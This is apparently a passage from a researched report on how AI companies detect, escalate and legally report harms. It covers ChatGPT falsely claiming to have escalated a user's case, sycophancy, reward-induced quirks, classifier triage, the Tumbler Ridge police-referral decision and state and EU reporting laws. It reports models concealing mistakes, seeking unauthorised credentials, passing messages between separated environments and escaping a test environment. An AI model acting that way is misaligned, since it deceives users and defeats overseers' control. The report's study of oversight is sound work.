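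Brooks then demanded that ChatGPT report itself, and it replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". Later messages described the conversation as a high-severity incident marked for human review. *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) reports that none of this was true. Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the messages so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

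A false confirmation that a report was received can be worse than no reporting channel, because a user who believes a safety team has the case may stop trying to reach one. Brooks kept trying. He wrote repeatedly to OpenAI's support staff, describing psychological harm and attaching excerpts. The replies were generic and included advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him. According to Adler, support never passed the case to the Trust & Safety team. The false confirmation was an intake failure and support's handling of the case was a triage failure, even though Brooks's report was very clear.

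Adler also ran the transcript through classifiers (programs that label text) that OpenAI had built with MIT and released publicly. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers labeled more than 85 percent of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 percent as affirming his "uniqueness". Adler concluded that anyone at OpenAI who had used these tools would have seen the signs.

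That conclusion needs a baseline. Adler studied one conversation, which he chose because it had gone badly, and someone following a recipe might also get replies that rarely disagree. The classifiers would be useful as an alarm only if such ordinary conversations score much lower. Even good classifiers would flag a huge number of people. With OpenAI's estimate of 560,000 people among 800 million weekly users, a classifier that caught 90 percent of those people and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else would flag about 8.5 million people a week, only 6 percent of them correctly.

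No support team could read 8.5 million conversations, so human review would require a far stricter filter. A loose filter could still trigger break reminders or less agreeable replies, which do little harm when they reach the wrong person. The difficulty of filtering does not excuse how the company handled Brooks's emails, because he had identified himself and it did not need a classifier to find him.

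OpenAI told Fortune that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved how it responds to people in distress. Others took their reports elsewhere. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions a woman who complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in March 2025 after her son's "delusional breakdown". The Decoder's *NYT reporter says ChatGPT is steering users who are losing touch* reports that ChatGPT repeatedly advised people caught up in conspiracy thinking or distress to email Kashmir Hill, a *New York Times* reporter. Hill was therefore receiving cases that OpenAI's own support desk might never have seen.

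### Complaints that looked like noise

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a problem that was less dangerous but harder to see. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that three separate bugs in the systems that run the models caused the problem, which at first looked like normal variation. One bug sent some requests to the wrong servers and, in its worst hour, on August 31, affected 16 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model.

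According to a status notice reprinted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), one bug began on August 5 and at first affected only a small percentage of requests. The problem grew from August 29. Anthropic's page on the incident, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company reported having identified the causes on September 12, more than five weeks after the bug began, and published its explanation on September 17.

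Complaints about a chatbot are hard to interpret because the same question can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next, and users always complain about some of the answers. The bugs described in Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) also produced different symptoms on different hardware, which makes it useful to count complaints separately for each kind. For example, a hypothetical service might run on three kinds of hardware and get about 100 complaints a day from each. The total varies between 200 and 400 with the news and new releases, while the count for each kind stays between 60 and 140. If a bug doubles the complaints from one kind, the total rises to 400, which is still within its usual range, but the count for that hardware reaches 200, well above its usual range. Similarly, Ford's engineers saw the pattern in fuel pump claims only after sorting them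 by season and date of manufacture.

Anthropic's own tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that scores only the final result then records a success, much as NASA's staff counted a near miss as a successful mission. Privacy controls also slowed the diagnosis. According to the company's explanation in Willison's *Anthropic*, engineers have limited access to users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so they could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. This limit protects people who tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, but it also means engineers can learn little from a complaint posted on social media without the conversation attached.

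Similar complaints returned in the spring of 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, traces them to three overlapping changes.

| Change | Dates in effect | Why Anthropic released it or missed the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Tests showed slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits |
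| Bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | March 26 to April 10 | It arose only after an hour's idleness, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it |
| Instruction to keep answers short | April 16 to April 20 | Weeks of testing found no decline; a broader test later showed a 3 percent drop |

Seven months after the earlier postmortem, Anthropic again reported that the complaints were at first hard to tell from normal variation and that neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problem. This time the faults were in a different part of the system. Part of the remedy is for more staff to use the same version as the public. Anthropic credited the people who had used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples with making the fixes possible.

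Users were partly right to suspect a deliberate change. The postmortem states that Anthropic never intentionally degrades its models. The model was unchanged on March 4, but the company had knowingly chosen a default that made it think less, and had told users so in a message inside the product. Users judged the answers they got and had no reason to distinguish the model from its settings. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described their anger nine days before the explanation appeared. Fortune (2026) then called the response slow, while Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent. Nobody outside the company can confirm its account of the causes, but users could compare the dates of the fixes with their own experience.

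OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published that month, describes a stranger case. Users had complained in November 2025 that the new GPT-5.1 model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed odd mentions of creatures in its answers asked colleagues to check for those too. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent after the launch. Staff did not find this especially alarming and moved on. Mentions of goblins increased further with GPT-5.4 some months later, and this time analysts sorted the answers by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of goblins, so goblins came up about 78 times as often in Nerdy answers as in the rest.

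A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style had favored answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit spread to other styles. OpenAI retired the personality and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and came out with the same habit. Staff added an instruction to OpenAI's coding tool to suppress it there. Closing the case in November was reasonable, since mentioning goblins did no harm. But as with the sycophancy, the underlying fault was a reward that taught the model something nobody intended. A company that ranks reports only by the harm of the symptom will leave such faults in place, and later models may inherit them.

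### Using models to look for trouble

In March 2025, OpenAI's staff could not have read every conversation to learn how common the strange ones were, but a model can read far more than they can. In September, OpenAI (2025) described an internal tool that sorts millions of support tickets a year by theme and lets employees ask about them in plain language. Using it, OpenAI found themes in the feedback on GPT-5 within days instead of weeks, and traced slow adoption of one feature to a faulty setup process. OpenAI's examples all concern product quality and sales, not safety.

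The company compared the tool's results with manual sorting by staff and with data scientists' models, and reports that they agreed. Managers also trusted the tool more when its findings matched what they were already hearing. Matching what managers already hear is a weak test for this purpose, because the most valuable finding would be one that no manager had heard.

Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes an OpenAI method aimed directly at unknown faults in the model. It works in three steps:

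1. A reasoning model reads past conversations from users whose settings allow it, and looks for ones in which the user's mood worsens.
2. It considers whether something ChatGPT did could have caused this, and quotes the evidence.
3. It groups the cases to show recurring problems.

Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. The method found a spreadsheet macro that deleted whole rows when the user may have wanted to clear only some cells. It also found a chatbot that kept promising background work it could not do, much as it had promised Brooks a review. From the conversations alone, the method reproduced known differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. OpenAI does not train its models to improve users' mood on this measure, which avoids the mistake it made with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

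Newer models were better than older ones at finding real problems without raising false alarms and at matching human experts' severity ratings. But Sheahan's test set contained a larger share of problem cases than real traffic does, which makes the results look better than they would on real traffic. Suppose a judge catches 80 percent of problem conversations and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. If half the test conversations contain a problem, 89 percent of its flags are correct. If one real conversation in a hundred contains a problem, only 7.5 percent of its flags are correct. "Twice as likely" is also hard to interpret, because twice a very small rate is still small and Sheahan does not give the rate.

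A more serious limit is that a search for worsening mood would probably miss a person whom the model is flattering into a delusion, because that person's mood improves for weeks. It would have found Brooks only after he realized what had happened. The method could not have replaced a test for sycophancy. To find people in his position, a company would also have to search for other signs, such as very long sessions, or read conversations at random.

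Sheahan suggests that the findings could "inform escalation where appropriate", but does not say who would receive them. Better detection would not have been enough for Brooks. Adler complained that the signal from the existing classifiers was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop", and even Brooks's own emails got no further than the support desk.

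## AI companies: reports about dangerous users and warnings from staff

Allan Brooks's emails got no further than the support desk, but in June 2025 a report about another ChatGPT user reached OpenAI's senior managers, who decided it was not serious enough to pass to the police.

### The account that OpenAI banned

Over several days that month, Jesse Van Rootselaar, of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the account for human review. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs that real violence might follow and urged senior managers to contact Canadian police. The managers decided not to, and OpenAI banned the account. On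 February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot dead her mother and younger brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

OpenAI's threshold for telling the police was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". Sixteen days after the shooting, its vice president of global policy, Ann O'Leary, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that in June the company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" (O'Leary, 2026). That may well be true. The attack was more than seven months away, so a reviewer could have applied the rule correctly and still not reported the case. GM's engineers misclassified the stalls, whereas OpenAI's staff seem to have recognized the danger, but the threshold kept them from reporting it.

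OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referring users to the police. Reviewers now consider that a user may be dangerous without ever mentioning a target, a weapon or a date, and mental health and behavioral experts help with hard cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to the police under the new criteria. But she placed the work with experts "several months ago", which suggests that OpenAI had at least begun to loosen the criteria before the shooting. If so, it applied them to new cases and did not recheck the accounts it had already banned. Guidant did something similar when it corrected new defibrillators but kept selling the old ones.

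Solomon asked for this second look in March. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that he wanted OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether the police should have it. The review would also show how many other accounts looked as alarming as this one but led to no harm, which nobody outside the company knows.

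After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second account, and despite a system meant to catch returning users, OpenAI discovered it only after her name became public. A ban lets the user know that someone has noticed, but does not alert anyone who could visit her or talk to her family. It also ends the conversations from which the company might have learned more. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox. Neither company could see the other's information, but the police could have asked both for it.

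Altman wrote to the people of Tumbler Ridge in the spring that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### How sure to be before calling the police

People often talk to chatbots about violence, and hardly any of them will hurt anyone. They write thrillers, ask about the news, or describe what they would like to do to a former boss. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives this variety as a reason for having trained people read flagged messages in context. Referring a user to the police discloses a private conversation, and that user may be a novelist or a frightened teenager. Sending armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can make things worse. If users come to expect referrals, those with violent thoughts may stop mentioning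 them, and the model then can't help calm them.

Some arithmetic shows how much these costs matter. Suppose p is the chance that a flagged user will attack, s the chance that a referral prevents the attack, L the harm an attack does, and c the harm a referral does to someone who would never have attacked. When p is small, referring the user does more good than harm if

p > c / (s × L).

With invented values of 10,000 for L and one in five for s, the threshold depends on c as follows.

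| Harm of a mistaken referral (c) | Refer when the chance of an attack is above | Referrals per attack prevented, at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 200 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 20 | 100 |

Reasonable people could accept thousands of mistaken referrals if they see a police visit as a nuisance, but far fewer if they think it can wreck a life. The chance that a referral prevents an attack, s, is just as uncertain. Officers who visit a person who has broken no law may have to leave, so nobody can say that a call in June 2025 would have saved anyone in February. This is also the best argument for requiring a threat to be imminent before a company reports it, since the police can do more about an attack planned for Friday than about one that may never happen.

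Still, even the strictest row of the table requires only a 5 percent chance, and "credible and imminent" seems to require much more. The low odds also describe flagged users in general. The chance must be higher once several trained reviewers have read an account and want to call the police, though only OpenAI's records could show how much higher. A company also has options between silence and a police referral. It could contact a parent, or ask a local crisis team to check on someone without handing over the whole conversation. Van Rootselaar had identified herself to ChatGPT as a minor with mental health problems, according to the judge in the lawsuits that followed.

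People rate the same choice more harshly after a bad outcome, and anyone judging this decision now knows how it ended. But the employees who urged a call did not know the outcome, and they based their view on the same messages the managers had. Disagreement among reviewers is evidence about p, so a company could, for example, let any two reviewers send a case to an outside expert, even if the rest think it falls short.

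It is unclear how much OpenAI's practice has changed. AI Law Wiki's *News OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) reports that employees were raising alarms about unreported threats as late as May, after the company had announced the looser criteria. It is a weak source that relies on unnamed people.

### What the lawsuits claim

Victims' families, survivors, the school district and the government of British Columbia have filed 41 lawsuits against OpenAI and Altman. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) covers 30 lawsuits that witnesses to the shooting announced in early September. David Eby, the province's premier, blamed these on OpenAI walking away from mediation.

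The plaintiffs describe the June decision differently from O'Leary. They say that two employees who reviewed the account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the authorities. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, the plaintiffs say the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, overruled those employees, which OpenAI denies. If staff applied a threshold in good faith and it turned out to be too high, OpenAI has fixed at least part of the problem by changing the criteria. If people responsible for the company's reputation made the decision, the failure was one of incentives, and new criteria might not help if the same people apply them. The company's internal messages from that month should show which account is right.

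OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss all the cases. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported dozens of such motions in September, and *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) describes another filed in November. Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI responds that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, that it had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment protects conversations with a chatbot as it protects books and video games.

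The company can consistently deny a legal duty while promising to make referrals voluntarily. If such a duty made a company liable only once an employee had read a threatening message, the company would have a reason to employ fewer people to read messages, much as the carmaker in the economic models investigates less when it expects bad news. Extending the duty to messages flagged by automated systems would weaken that reason, but the company might then have a reason to make those systems less sensitive.

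The court had not ruled on dismissal by December 5, 2026. In the latest decision, on December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that Van Rootselaar's chat logs be released on December 8, except for those about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had argued for secrecy, citing Canadian privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts the disclosure of electronic messages. The judge noted that neither the Canadian police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that OpenAI had not shown that the Act covers ChatGPT.

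The logs may shift attention from the missing phone call to ChatGPT's replies. According to The Canadian Press, two Mother Jones articles this fall reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made and advised her on improving it. If the logs confirm this, OpenAI also had a faulty product, which it could have corrected without being sure of her intentions.

### The people who read the chats

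At OpenAI, automated systems flag accounts, and trained reviewers dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case to a smaller group. That group investigates serious cases using structured criteria, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI seems to have few people doing this work. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that has to search millions of messages and cannot keep up.

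In a hypothetical case where filters flag one in 10,000 of 800 million weekly users, reviewers would receive 80,000 accounts a week. At ten minutes each, reading them would take about 13,300 hours, the full working week of 333 people. A team of 30 could read 7,200 accounts, or 9 percent. Software would then select which accounts the team reads, and even a criterion as careful as the one O'Leary described would apply only to those. If the team instead read accounts in order of arrival, it would fall further behind every week, so even a correct judgment might come after the harm.

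OpenAI can depend less on reviewers by improving the model's replies. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that work with more than 170 mental health experts cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 percent. OpenAI measured this itself, against its own standards. Better replies would reach every user at once, including those no reviewer gets to, but they would not alert anyone other than the user.

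The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old American who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm and that the company did not step in. Their central claim, according to AI Humanist, a newsletter whose author read the 40-page complaint, is that ChatGPT assisted and encouraged him. OpenAI told PolitiFact that the suit quotes selected parts of the chats that need more context, and said it had given the court the full transcripts under seal. In a court filing, it said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case was still before the court in December 2025.

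Both sides could be right about the numbers, since a model can recommend a helpline a hundred times in conversations that a classifier flags hundreds of times. If the parents' allegation is true, the triage system flagged individual messages, but nobody added up the flags for each person. Philips similarly judged complaints about its foam one at a time. A rule that sent an account to a human reader after the tenth flag would avoid this, and would intrude less on privacy than a police referral.

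OpenAI introduced parental controls that fall. Parents who link their account to their child's can receive an alert if the system and a reviewer detect signs of acute distress, but they do not see the conversations. An alert is a less drastic step than a police referral, and most parents would presumably forgive a false alarm. However, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes a report that found the alerts had not arrived. Several American states have also subpoenaed OpenAI over possible harm to users. In a statement to the Associated Press, which Condon quotes, the company pointed to the parental controls and to a system that estimates users' ages.

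### Warnings about testing

Employees can send field signals too. In 2026, two OpenAI employees told top executives that nobody was adequately monitoring the newest models during testing, in emails that reporters have seen. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Months later, models under evaluation got out of their test environment and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, where they reached a limited amount of private data. OpenAI has called it the most severe event of its kind so far.

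The emails date from before the incident and correctly warned about weak monitoring during tests, though reporters, like official inquiries, seldom look for warnings that weren't followed by harm. The executives' reported answer is more telling, because they did not dispute the danger and gave the schedule as their reason for going on. According to an AI-generated summary that The Straits Times ran with the article, OpenAI responded that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on issues that people report.

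Some OpenAI staff had questioned the company's security practices before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Reuters heard the concerns from five sources, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI* (2026) summarizes them as being about access to code, research documents and internal tools. OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. Loose access to documents is a different problem from poor monitoring of a test, and the older warnings don't show that anyone foresaw the 2026 incident. But they make it harder to regard the two emails as an isolated complaint.

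Many security experts think basic precautions would have prevented many of the recent incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, partly agrees. Chen told Axios that models had improved faster than OpenAI expected and that the company also needed to change some things internally.

### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On September 16, 2026, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, in which models had concealed mistakes, looked for credentials they had no permission to use, put files on the public internet, or passed messages between training environments that were supposed to be separate. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure that it announced the same day for future cases:

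1. Any employee may flag a suspected incident, and the safety and alignment teams review it.
2. The reviewers put the case on one of three tracks, called "ready for disclosure", "minor investigation" and "larger investigation".
3. OpenAI aims to publish a case on the first track within 6 business days and one on the second within 12. The third track is mainly for complex cases that involve other organizations, and it takes longer.
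4. An employee who believes that OpenAI should disclose an incident, but whose colleagues overrule them, can take the matter to senior leaders.

OpenAI says it will lean toward publishing when it isn't sure an incident matters, and that it may publish a first notice before it finishes investigating. Security, legal obligations and duties to third parties can still delay the details. The earliest of the six incidents dated from the previous October, about eleven months before anyone outside the company heard of it, so even a 12-day target would be a large improvement.

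The procedure addresses several faults in the older cases. Staff can flag something on suspicion alone, whereas at GM a concern needed a business case. The preference for publishing lowers the threshold, and an appeal gives a case a second route after a committee has decided it. But the targets apply only to cases that already have a track, and Fried and Sabin mention no limit on how long a case can wait for one. GM's average of 13 days to a decision looked quick for the same reason. A reviewer who is reluctant to publish could also choose the third track, which has no fixed number of days.

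The appeal also goes no further than senior leaders. In the two emails about testing, top executives had already heard the concern and put the release date first. An appeal to the same people would work better for a case that a middle manager has held back than for one the executives would rather not publish. The procedure covers only misbehavior by models, so an employee who wanted to tell the police about a user like Van Rootselaar, or who came across emails like Brooks's, would need another route.

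Little is public about how staff have used the procedure since September. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had violated its protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, the three deny being the source of one leak to the press and say they followed the working norms of the time. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

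OpenAI may have had good reasons for the dismissals that it cannot publish because it has to protect confidential information. The three also have reputations to defend. By their own account, staff had until then been able to raise safety concerns and disagree openly, which counts against a pattern of punishing dissent at OpenAI. Their main complaint is that former colleagues no longer know which contacts with outside experts are allowed and have become afraid to speak. That effect does not depend on why OpenAI dismissed them, just as the GM quality manager who held back on safety was reacting to what he believed had happened to his predecessor. OpenAI could reduce the fear by publishing the rules that the three broke, with examples of what is still allowed, and by reporting how many cases employees have flagged and appealed.

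## Reporting laws: what they require and when the clock starts

OpenAI sets its own targets for disclosing incidents, and nobody can fine it for missing them. A legal deadline for telling an authority is harder to ignore, but much depends on what starts the reporting clock. Under some rules it starts when the firm learns something the rule defines, and under others when the firm makes a decision the rule defines. In the second case, the firm can delay the deadline by delaying the decision.

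### Carmakers

*Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, gives a carmaker five working days to tell NHTSA about a defect, starting when the carmaker determines that the defect is related to safety. *FMVSR Interpretation* (Carter, 1971), a letter from NHTSA, records that the truck maker International Harvester asked for 15 days instead, counted from the same determination.

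In GM's case, the start of the reporting period mattered far more than its length. GM told NHTSA about the ignition switch five working days after its formal decision, but about 20 months after the people handling the case knew the probable cause.

In 1983 a federal court held, in another case against GM, that the duty to report arises once a maker should have determined that a safety defect exists, even if it reaches that conclusion later. But somebody has to prove afterward what the firm should have concluded, which is harder if the firm classed the fault as an annoyance, kept the case out of the formal process and took few notes. The $35 million that GM paid for reporting late was the most NHTSA could demand at the time. Congress raised the limit to $105 million in 2015.

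### Early warning data

Congress had already tried a reporting deadline that companies could not delay. In 2000, Firestone recalled millions of tires that could lose their tread, many of them fitted to Ford Explorers. NHTSA eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths in the United States. Ford had been replacing such tires in other countries before the American recall, and no law required it to tell NHTSA. The TREAD Act, passed that year, required companies to report foreign recalls. It also created the early warning system that NHTSA's *Reporting of Information and Documents About Potential Defects* (2002) put into effect. Large carmakers must send the agency quarterly reports of deaths and injuries, along with counts of complaints, warranty claims and field reports, whether or not they think anything is wrong.

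Because the quarter's end starts this clock, a firm gains no time by putting off a decision. It can still make the data useless by filing them under the wrong part, as GM did when it coded its fatal crashes. The data also help only if the regulator uses them. The 2015 audit by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the cars in GM's ignition recall before GM announced it. The agency also had the Wisconsin police report that connected the switch to the airbags, but staff who reviewed it in 2007 missed the connection. The auditors also found that the agency did not check whether carmakers' data were complete and did not follow standard statistical practice in analyzing them.

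NHTSA might not have found the cause in its data even with better methods, because stalls have many causes. But the police report stated the cause, and understanding it required no statistics.

### Device makers

Medical device makers have a longer deadline, but it takes much less evidence to start their clock. *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me* (eCFR) gives them 30 calendar days to report after they receive information, from any source, that reasonably suggests a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. They must also report a malfunction that would be likely to do so if it happened again, so the rule covers near misses. *21 CFR Part 803* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) treats the firm as aware as soon as any employee is. Even an opinion can be enough to start the clock, under *Generally Applicable Requirements for Individual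 Adverse Event Reports* (Code of Federal Regulations).

A device maker also can't safely decline to investigate, because it must report what it could learn by contacting the hospital or testing the device, as well as what it already knows. Philips instead judged each complaint unreportable based on what it thought the evidence suggested.

The rules also set a shorter deadline of five working days, counted from when a manager learns, from a trend analysis or otherwise, that the firm must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm. A firm that never analyzes trends is much less likely to trigger this deadline. The FDA has done little to make up for this. In 2009 the health department's inspector general found that FDA staff did not consistently read new device reports promptly and rarely acted when makers sent them late.

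### The AI rules in December 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws for developers of the largest AI models, and the European Union has separate duties for general-purpose models and for high-risk uses. The state laws share most of their wording. New York amended its law in March 2026 partly to match California's definitions, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

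| Rule | Who must report | Which incidents | What starts the clock | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 1, 2026 | Developers of a model trained with over 10^26 operations | "Critical safety incidents" | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | The same | Determining that one occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
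| Illinois SB 315, from January 1, 2027 | The same as California | The same | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk, since August 2, 2025 | Makers of the most capable models, presumed to be those above 10^25 operations | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Under the code of practice, learning that the model was involved | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
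| EU, high-risk systems, from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring | The same | Establishing a causal link or its reasonable likelihood, with an outer limit counted from awareness | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Set by member states |

The later EU dates come from an amendment in force since July 27, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day reporting deadline. The European Commission has been able to fine makers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

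The state laws define a critical safety incident narrowly. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, the term covers four things:

1. unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or bodily injury
2. harm from a catastrophic risk
3. loss of control of a model, if this causes death or bodily injury
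4. a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it

A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Only the last of the four kinds of incident can occur before anyone is harmed.

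If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident could very soon kill or seriously injure someone, all three states also require it to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Even a credible threat from a user does not start this clock, because it is not a critical safety incident.

### Not knowing, and small fines

SB 53 does not define "discovering". A developer could argue that it had discovered nothing until an internal review concluded that it had, much as GM started the clock at its formal decision. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* make this argument harder, because learning the facts starts the clock even if nobody has drawn the conclusion. But the developer still has to learn the facts. Unlike the device rules, none of the three laws specifies whether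 a support agent's knowledge counts as the company's, or holds a developer responsible for what a reasonable inquiry would have found.

The states require large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. Failing to follow the framework is a violation, so a company that promised to search its logs and didn't could be fined, while one that promised little would be less likely to be. The EU's code goes further by naming places to look for incidents, including police reports, news stories and social media.

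The states can fine only large developers, although smaller ones must also report. A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.01 percent for one with $10 billion. The EU's maximum fine for the larger company would be $300 million. The state fine is small and a company pays it only if someone finds out, so it is unlikely to change many decisions. Companies may worry more about losing trust if they are caught breaking the law.

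Illinois adds an annual audit by an independent third party from 2028. The statute requires the audit to cover compliance with "this Section", which covers the framework and published reports, while the duty to report incidents is in another section. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as testing compliance with the Act's requirements. Auditors must assess internal controls and will see how the developer says it identifies incidents, but the law does not tell them to check for incidents the developer failed to report.

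### Would the known cases have counted?

The GPT-4o update, the emails from distressed users and OpenAI's decision about the Tumbler Ridge account all date from 2025, before SB 53 took effect. If they happened now, the state laws probably wouldn't require OpenAI to report any of them.

The GPT-4o update flattered users, but it did not deceive OpenAI, which kept control of the model and could roll it back. OpenAI has not disclosed how much computing power it used to train GPT-4o, so the model may not count as a frontier model under these laws. The EU's rules could apply, because the code of practice covers serious harm to mental health and allows 15 days to report it. Launching the update would not start the clock, but the clock would start if OpenAI learned that the model had probably contributed to a user's psychiatric hospitalization.

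The emails that reached Altman in March 2025 came from thrilled users and did not describe an injury. Allan Brooks's emails to support did describe psychological harm, but no state law requires companies to report that. If ChatGPT were a medical device and the harm he described were serious enough, OpenAI would have had 30 days to report it from when the first support agent read his message, whether or not the case reached the right team.

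In the Tumbler Ridge case, nobody had been harmed when OpenAI banned the account in June, and none of the AI laws requires a company to report a dangerous user. The state laws would not have applied after the shooting either, because eight deaths fall below their threshold and a person, not a model acting on its own, carried out the attack. The EU's definition includes deaths that a model indirectly led to. If the chat logs show that ChatGPT's advice contributed, a comparable shooting in Europe could require a report within ten days, too late to prevent the attack.

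SB 53's whistleblower protection would not have helped the employees who wanted to call the police. It covers only staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. The Act also requires large developers to give those staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates on each disclosure and a quarterly report to directors.

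There is a good argument for a narrow definition. If OpenAI had to report each of the 560,000 users it estimates show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week, a state office would receive 80,000 reports a day, more than NHTSA received in all of 2014. Requiring quarterly totals, as the TREAD Act does, would avoid this. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has a limited version of this requirement. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services.

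### What the states heard in 2026

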